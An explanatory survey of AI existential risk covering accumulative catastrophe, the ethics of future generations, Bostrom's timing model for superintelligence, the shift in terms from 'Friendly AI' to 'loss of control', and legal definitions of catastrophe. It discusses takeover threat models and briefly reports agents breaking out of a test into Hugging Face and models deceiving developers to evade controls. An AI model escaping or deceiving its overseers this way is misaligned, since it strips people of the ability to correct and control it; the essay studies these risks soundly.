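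In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a series of AI-related harms could also lead to extinction or irreversible decline. A *decisive* AI existential risk is the risk that a single abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, causes this outcome. An *accumulative* one builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

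Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers have had years to exploit badly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. A healthier society might have got through the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

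Accumulative risk also exposes a gap in definitions that judge one event at a time. Suppose ten crises each destroy 20% of the future's remaining expected value. What is left at the end is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

Together the crises destroy 89% of the value, but each one alone falls well short of Greaves's 50% threshold. The definition gives the right answer only if the whole series counts as one event.

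An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. As *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations* describes, past collapses were local, and the world recovered from the fall of Rome, though it took centuries. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That connectedness explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy did recover from COVID-19. A better reply is that Rome's neighbours survived its fall, whereas a global collapse would leave no neighbours to learn from. Even so, the blackout scenario would need an explanation of why hundreds of millions of survivors could never rebuild.

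Jedlička objects that this story, like gradual disempowerment, assumes people will hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for rules on AI. The textile workers did not stop the machines, but resistance on a larger scale could change how a country uses AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes them less likely to all become fragile at the same time.

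The two kinds of risk are defined by their causes, and neither implies a particular outcome. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a sudden nuclear war could leave people alive at bare subsistence, while AI systems could gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once. They were answering Vredenburgh, who argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that accumulative risks are especially hard for a precautionary rule to catch. If a rule forbids any policy with more than a 1% chance of disaster, and each year of AI development adds 0.2 percentage points, no single year breaks the rule. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the rule should apply to the total risk, which passes 1% in the sixth year, and should also take into account that each year of development makes the next harder to stop. They accept that in practice it may be very hard to tell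 when the total has passed the limit.

The word "accumulative" has since been applied to milder harms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses it for any risk that builds up through repeated everyday use of AI, and argues that such risks get too little attention because no single event makes them visible. Many of these risks could be serious without threatening civilisation.

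### Do recoverable catastrophes deserve separate priority?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people would say that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might last another billion years.

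His conclusion depends on how likely they are to rebuild. Let D be the value of the lives of everyone now alive, F the value of the future that peace would allow, and r the share of F that the 1% who survive could be expected to achieve. Then

loss from peace to the 99% war = 0.99D + (1 − r)F

loss from the 99% war to the 100% war = 0.01D + rF.

If F is vastly larger than D, the second loss is greater only when r is more than about one half. Someone who cares a great deal about the long future but thinks the survivors would probably never recover should therefore disagree with Parfit. This is why 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* calls the chance of recovery a question of great practical importance. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so on Rodriguez's estimates the species would very probably survive. Jehn's doubts about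 a second industrial revolution, however, make r much less certain.

People who give the most weight to the long-term future see recoverable disasters as comparatively minor. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. On this view, a billion deaths followed by a full recovery would be a small loss compared with extinction. Whether future generations should count for that much is a separate dispute.

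There are still good reasons to prioritize these catastrophes separately. They are more likely than extinction, since almost anything that could kill everyone could more easily kill a tenth of humanity. They are also easier to study, because history contains smaller versions of them but no human extinction. And they would be horrifying even if humanity recovered. One research team estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Another team expects such a war to produce much less smoke and a less severe outcome, but a fraction of that toll would still be the worst disaster in history.

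Even someone who cares only about the long-term future has reason to work on recoverable catastrophes, because some could become permanent. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 20% chance of a global catastrophe this century and 5% of such catastrophes end in permanent ruin, they contribute one percentage point of existential risk. Denkenberger and colleagues compared preparing for a worldwide loss of industry with research on AI safety, judging both by their effects on the long-term future. One of their models gave 88% confidence that preparation would still be the better use of money after $30 million had been spent on it, and another gave about 50%. Both strongly favoured spending the first dollars on preparation. Some of the researchers work for an organisation that promotes this kind of preparation, and their comparison dates from 2021, when advanced AI seemed further away.

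### Resilience as the main goal

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They would make resilience the main aim of policy, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments, arguing that this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

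This is good advice for case 6 and for accumulative risk, where the danger comes from society's growing fragility. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly suggests that a civilisation able to handle ordinary catastrophes would have more resources, more foresight and a greater ability to coordinate when it faced a threat of extinction.

Critics dispute the assumption that there will be time to adapt. In "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that AI was already spreading quickly and that governments should prepare for speculative dangers before the evidence is complete. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with members of the group, in which both sides agreed that AI able to do essentially everything humans can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. This matters because resilience depends on people being able to withstand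 harm and learn from it, and an AI takeover might leave them no chance to do either.

Some preparation would help in both situations. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that humanity might one day deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. Governments would be much more willing to do that if they already knew how to feed people without electricity.

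## Harm to people alive today and the loss of future generations

If AI killed everyone, more than eight billion people would die, and everyone who might have lived after them would never exist. Almost everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the missing generations would be a further loss. Parfit assumed they would be when he compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills 100%. The answer affects how much to spend on preventing extinction and how long to wait before building superintelligence.

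On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. An extra happy person makes the world better, so an empty future lacks all the good that later people would have enjoyed. On *person-affecting views*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off, so on these views extinction is bad only for the people who die or suffer in it.

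Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who held the total view, thought it would be the "greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone alive freely decided not to have children and lived out a contented life. Jan Narveson, who defended a person-affecting view, saw nothing bad in it.

Both views have awkward results. The total view can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are superb. A strict person-affecting view gives the distant future almost no weight, because our choices affect who will exist, as in Shiller's climate example. One can also take a middle position and care about future generations, but less than about people already alive.

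### Eight million expected lives

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers considers what it would be worth for mathematicians to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only people alive now, the answer is

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million expected lives.

This is an average. The work would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survived, but there is one chance in a thousand that it would save everyone.

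Governments often convert such numbers into money using the *value of a statistical life*. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one expected life. MacAskill uses this figure, which is roughly the official American one, to estimate that the United States should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the risk of everyone in the country dying by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying $10 million by the expected number of lives saved gives about $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 a person. The true figure may be lower, because many people could not afford $10,000 and researchers usually ask what people would pay to avoid risks about a tenth as large. MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend such sums, but thinks they show how much hidden demand there is for safety.

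In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious version of this calculation. They consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

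The 0.1 points is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. But with the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, it breaks even at about 0.025 points.

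Only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one chance in 65,000. This threshold is much easier to meet, and it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

Shulman and Thornley also estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. For AI, they treat Ord's 10% chance of an *existential catastrophe* this century as a chance of at least five billion deaths, even though that term includes futures where people survive. Their cost-benefit calculation doesn't depend on this step, but it counts only deaths, so it gives no value to preventing disempowerment that kills nobody.

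Shulman and Thornley prefer their argument to one based on future generations partly because the latter "overshoots". If the loss of those generations outweighed everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, but voters would remove a government that did so. Their own argument would not justify funding some measures, such as refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild civilisation, because these do little for most people alive today. They would fund refuges only as far as the public is willing to pay for the sake of the future.

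### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives are at stake. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars and that 10^10 people could live around each. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10^13 potential lives. If the settlers were digital minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

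Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion years, starting it ten million years late would lose 1% of it. Raising the chance that it never starts by one percentage point would lose the same amount in expectation. On the total view, people should therefore accept a ten-million-year delay to lower existential risk by one percentage point. This supports Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

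The number of future lives at stake remains huge even if nobody leaves Earth. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic. (He treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, so his results do not directly cover futures with survivors.)

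Bostrom's calculation concerns the *cumulative* risk of extinction over a billion years, but people today can mostly affect only the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. Many researchers who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%. A seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require making every century about 100,000 times safer.

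Thorstad's next objection is that the sums ignore *background risk*, the chance that something else will destroy humanity later. Suppose the population stays at ten billion, people live for a century, and every later century carries the same extinction risk, r. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 points then saves, on average,

0.001 × 10 billion ÷ r

lives, including those in the present century. If r is 20%, the answer is 50 million. If r is 1%, it is a billion, and if humanity would otherwise be safe for a million years, it is 100 billion. At 20%, the future still matters more than the people alive today, but only by a factor of about five. Thorstad points out the odd consequence that the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the *less* they should value surviving the present century.

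He applies both corrections to a published estimate of the value of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. In the most favourable of its three models, the cost of saving a year of life was between $0.125 and $5. With a background risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the spending affects only this century's risk. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

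Finally, he objects that the sums assume a large, stable population. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion, which would leave fewer future lives to save.

The main reply is that risk may be high now but soon fall to a very low level, which is known as the *Time of Perils* hypothesis. Even a 10% chance that surviving this century leads to a million safe years would raise the 50 million lives in the example to about 10 billion. Thorstad largely sets this hypothesis aside, but his objections show how much the case for the astronomical value of reducing extinction risk depends on it. Anyone making that case needs to explain what would keep humanity safe for so long. Aligned superintelligence is one candidate.

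### How long should humanity wait for superintelligence?

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age and disease. Over seven weeks, about as many people die as a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would save on average. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it would mean that many people alive today die who could have been saved. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this should make someone with a person-affecting view care more about speed, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) calculates how much more.

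The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

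(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This startling figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom adds that the acceptable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence might be higher still, because it would not necessarily kill everyone. Judged only by its effects on people alive today, test case 2, in which humans live well on Earth under a misaligned AI, may not be a catastrophe, and could be an improvement if the AI cured ageing. On the total view, nearly all potential value could be lost in the same future, depending on what the AI did with the rest of the universe.

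The next version allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and t the number of years before launch. Expected remaining life is

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) × 1,400.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until then, the chance that the launch succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is:

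| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Launching at once can be better for people alive today than waiting a year, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, a year's wait lowers it by only half a percentage point. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so 1.25% of the population lose the long lives they would have had. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, the first year's wait lowers it by five points and is clearly worthwhile.

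Bostrom then adds complications to the model. Valuing distant years less usually favours a later launch, as does giving less weight to each extra year of a very long life. A better quality of life after launch favours an earlier one, as does giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor. Safety research may also speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so in many versions of the model the best strategy is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by pushing work into secret military projects, and says that the model alone does not support any particular policy.

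On the total view, if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 170 years instead of nine, assuming a good future would last a billion years and nothing else threatened humanity. It would be about 30 years if other dangers carried a 20% risk of extinction per century until superintelligence ended them. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept more.

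### Criticisms of the timing model

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy, or the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient can weigh such things before agreeing to surgery, whereas a planner would decide about superintelligence for everyone. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting stance was one part of a more plausible view, and that he would not endorse it all things considered.

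In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to a company or government taking the risk for everyone. But a majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because a minority of elderly people who want to take the risk could be outvoted and die during the delay.

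Other readers questioned the model's list of outcomes, which treats death as the worst result even though a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude or worse. The model also gives no probability that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait, and one version of the model includes a sudden fall in death rates, but the likelihood of such a fall matters a great deal to a 30-year-old deciding whether to gamble on superintelligence now.

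One reader tested the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of about 9, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Even people who care mainly about themselves and their contemporaries could therefore favour a much longer delay than the model recommends.

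## How the words changed, from "Friendly AI" to "loss of control"

People who warn about AI have changed their vocabulary several times since 2000. Roughly, terms about lost potential became popular first, then terms about death, and then, among governments, terms about losing control. What people actually feared followed this order much less closely.

### From friendliness to existential risk

In September 2000 Yudkowsky began a "small subpaper" on what he called *Friendly AI*. About eight months later, he announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) that it was more than twice as long as the rest of the work it belonged to. The published version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), uses the term for AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions help humans and do not harm them.

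"Friendly" describes how such a system behaves and does not imply a human instinct for friendship. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, contrasts Friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The term drew attention more to the kind of AI people should build than to what would happen if they failed. But Yudkowsky also described failure, including an example in which an AI asked to solve a famous mathematics problem turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

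Bostrom's 2002 term *existential risk* names the outcome instead, and covers nuclear war and asteroids as well as AI. He argued that these risks needed a new category because people had learned to manage wars, epidemics and earthquakes by trial and error, and trial and error could not work for a disaster that allowed no recovery.

In Bostrom's definition, the risks had lost potential in common, but he subtitled the paper as an analysis of "Human Extinction Scenarios". It sorted the risks into four classes, an early version of those in his 2013 paper. The first was *bangs*, or sudden extinctions. In a *crunch*, humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, meaning vastly enhanced in abilities and lifespan. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what we value. Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and gave almost the same example as Yudkowsky.

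### The control problem and alignment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used *control problem* to mean how the makers of a superintelligence could get the results they wanted from it. They might shape the system's goals, which is roughly what Friendly AI meant, or limit what it can do, such as by sealing it off from the internet. In 2001, Yudkowsky had assumed as a precaution that nobody could constrain a powerful AI by force.

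*Alignment* spread at about the same time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had begun using the term "value alignment". Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a research agenda in 2014 that called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. That is close to the 2001 definition of Friendly AI, so the new word probably reflects a new audience rather than a change in the feared outcome. The field was trying to recruit university computer scientists, and "alignment" sounds more like an engineering problem than "friendly", which suggests a robot companion.

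The word "alignment" doesn't refer to a catastrophe, which made its meaning easy to dilute. In 2022, OpenAI described training language models to follow users' instructions as aligning them. That was a reasonable use of the word, but it meant a company could report progress on alignment without addressing whether superintelligence would kill people.

### Blunter words

"AI safety" had also widened to cover problems such as biased algorithms and offensive chatbots. In reaction to this dilution, Yudkowsky helped to popularise the term *AI notkilleveryoneism* online in the early 2020s. The word is ugly, but its meaning is clear, and few companies are likely to use it in their publicity.

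In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov urges people to use "doom" only for extinction. Someone who fears extinction may warn of existential risk instead, because the broader claim is easier to defend. But existential risk also includes disempowerment, which some listeners expect even in a good future, so they can accept the claim without becoming worried.

The phrase "AI takeover" has roots in fiction, where robots have seized power since at least Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Researchers used it more after 2022, when Ajeya Cotra argued that the easiest path to transformative AI probably led to takeover unless developers took specific precautions. The term doesn't specify what happens to people afterward, so two researchers can both work on preventing a takeover even if one expects it to cause extinction and the other expects humans to be kept in comfortable captivity.

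*p(doom)* doesn't even specify the event. The term began as something of an in-joke among people who worried about AI, and reached the newspapers in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. People could use it to quickly compare how worried they were without agreeing on what they were worried about. The related label "doomer", often an insult, is just as vague. It can describe someone who thinks a catastrophe is merely plausible or someone who thinks it is inevitable.

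In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, used a much more definite word, "extinction". Its one-sentence, 22-word statement called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Because the statement was so short, experts who disagreed about causes, timing and remedies could also sign it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the statement to show how widely senior researchers share the concern.

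The intended audience now included politicians and the public, many of whom had never heard of existential risk. Most people understand the word "extinction", though its meaning is less clear if humanity has successors.

### Loss of control and disempowerment

Governments preferred the phrase "loss of control". In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where one round table discussed loss of control over the most advanced AI. The closing declaration, which the United States and China joined, mentioned problems of control and "catastrophic" harm but not extinction. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Official reports also use the phrase, but they define it in different ways.

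"Loss of control" suits officials because they can use it without predicting everyone's death. It also comes in degrees, so they can point to small examples that have already happened. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) uses 失控 ("loss of control") for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Zhong Yan also uses the word for AI escaping human control altogether. The commentary gives Hinton's estimate of 10–20% as the chance of *complete* loss of control, although newspapers have reported it as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

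A shared term can still help diplomacy. A speaker in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes expert talks between the two countries that cover loss-of-control risks and try to clarify terminology. (CISS is Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.)

*Gradual disempowerment*, from 2025, reflects a real change in what people feared, or at least in how they expected it to happen. "Takeover" implies that someone takes power, and Kulveit and his co-authors needed a name for humans losing influence without anyone seizing it. The idea had a precedent in Bostrom's "whimpers", which are also slow and irrevocable, though they happen to a posthuman civilisation.

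### Current statements and proposed bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, used most of these terms in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to loss of freedom, dignity and control, and possible extinction. The list is broad enough that signatories as different as Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, could each find in it the danger they cared about.

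The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose organisers want to keep "humans in charge". Ekō, a campaign group that also endorses the declaration, collects signatures for *Say No To Reckless AI*, a text by Stop the Race to Replace Humans. That text repeats the 2025 conditions for building superintelligence almost word for word, and condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". In 2002, Bostrom wrote that if humanity could never become posthuman, it would have suffered a "crunch", which he counted as a type of existential catastrophe. People who sign *Say No To Reckless AI* are therefore rejecting much of what he thought humanity might lose.

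The wording of the American bills has become more deadly. A March draft of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with warnings of "catastrophic consequences". In early September, Sanders and Casar proposed banning systems able to carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the phrase had become "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A system able to destroy humanity could presumably disempower it too, so adding "destruction" probably changes the bill's tone more than its scope.

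ControlAI, another group campaigning for a ban, has "control" in its name and puts extinction at the top of its website, *Superintelligent AI*. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). People who fear extinction and people who fear irrelevance could both support a limit on intelligence, because it isn't tied to a particular outcome.

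### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* itself published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. This warning comes at the end of a list of dangers that starts with deepfakes and includes autonomous weapons and attacks on water and power systems. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the warning in a digest, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

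*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The post also gives two reasons for caution: some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and the essay may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

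Qing Yuan wants laws, monitoring and emergency plans that keep AI under human control at all times, but also wants industry to have room to experiment and does not call for AI development to slow down. The essay is good evidence that warnings about human survival are now acceptable in a leading party journal, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government will do.

### From lost potential to death to control?

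Writers discussed control of machines before the term "Friendly AI" existed. In 1951 Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In 2023, too, the language of control came first: the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause asked in March whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", two months before the extinction statement. Warnings of extinction also continued after officials had adopted the language of control. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction.

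Bengio and Hinton both signed the extinction statement, and a year later they put their names to the paper about losing control, which also mentions extinction. They still feared extinction, and saw loss of control as a way it could happen.

The supposed pattern holds in one respect, since lost potential has almost disappeared from public campaigns. None of the 2026 statements and bills presents a failure to settle other galaxies as a danger. Campaigners usually have one sentence, too little to explain an idea that philosophers can spend a chapter on. Researchers still take the concern seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, lists the lock-in of values as a separate challenge from AI takeover.

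### Persuasive words and plain ones

Politicians sometimes choose a word for its effect. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

An essay from Tsinghua CISS argues that governments and companies routinely describe AI in terms that suit their own interests. On this account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies seem both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. Europe prefers "trustworthy AI", which suits its experience as a regulator, and China's phrase "global public good" challenges Western dominance. OpenAI's emphasis on alignment draws attention to its own research strengths. A newspaper version in the *Inquirer*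 adds that "we construct risk narratives first".

This may explain why some organisations adopted a term, but not where the term came from. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A warning can also be true even if a company benefits from it.

Even plain wording can become misleading when campaigners paraphrase it. ControlAI tells visitors that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement only grouped the two together as priorities and did not say they were equally likely to kill everyone.

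The best argument for the word "extinction" is that it makes a claim easier to check. If AI killed 99% of humanity, a forecast of extinction would be wrong, but someone who had forecast "doom" could still claim to be right. Critics can also ask how an AI would reach people on remote islands. "Loss of control" is harder to question because it might mean a breached test environment or the permanent end of human rule.

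But a clear claim can still have a very uncertain probability. Much of the evidence about whether AI could cause extinction has to come from smaller failures of control, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A warning is easiest to assess if it describes the failure that has already happened, the deaths that might follow and each step in between.

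## How laws and official reports define catastrophe and loss of control

Lawmakers need definitions that companies can follow and courts can apply. Most have set thresholds for deaths and financial damage that are far lower than those researchers use. Under California's AI law, 51 deaths or serious injuries can count as a catastrophe. The most common research threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times higher.

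### California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage or losses.

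All the harm has to come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

A second term, *critical safety incident*, covers events that developers have to report to the state within 15 days. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

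New York's law originally used the term "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced it with California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with the frontier AI law that Illinois has enacted.

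In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. The narrower bill that Newsom later signed had no equivalent to that last category. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

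### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market. That effect can come from the models' wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, but the Act does set a threshold for computation. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's cutoff.

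A *serious incident* under the Act can be much smaller. It can be one death or serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system causes it "directly or indirectly". It can also be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that loss of control in this sense isn't necessarily permanent.

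### Federal bills in the United States

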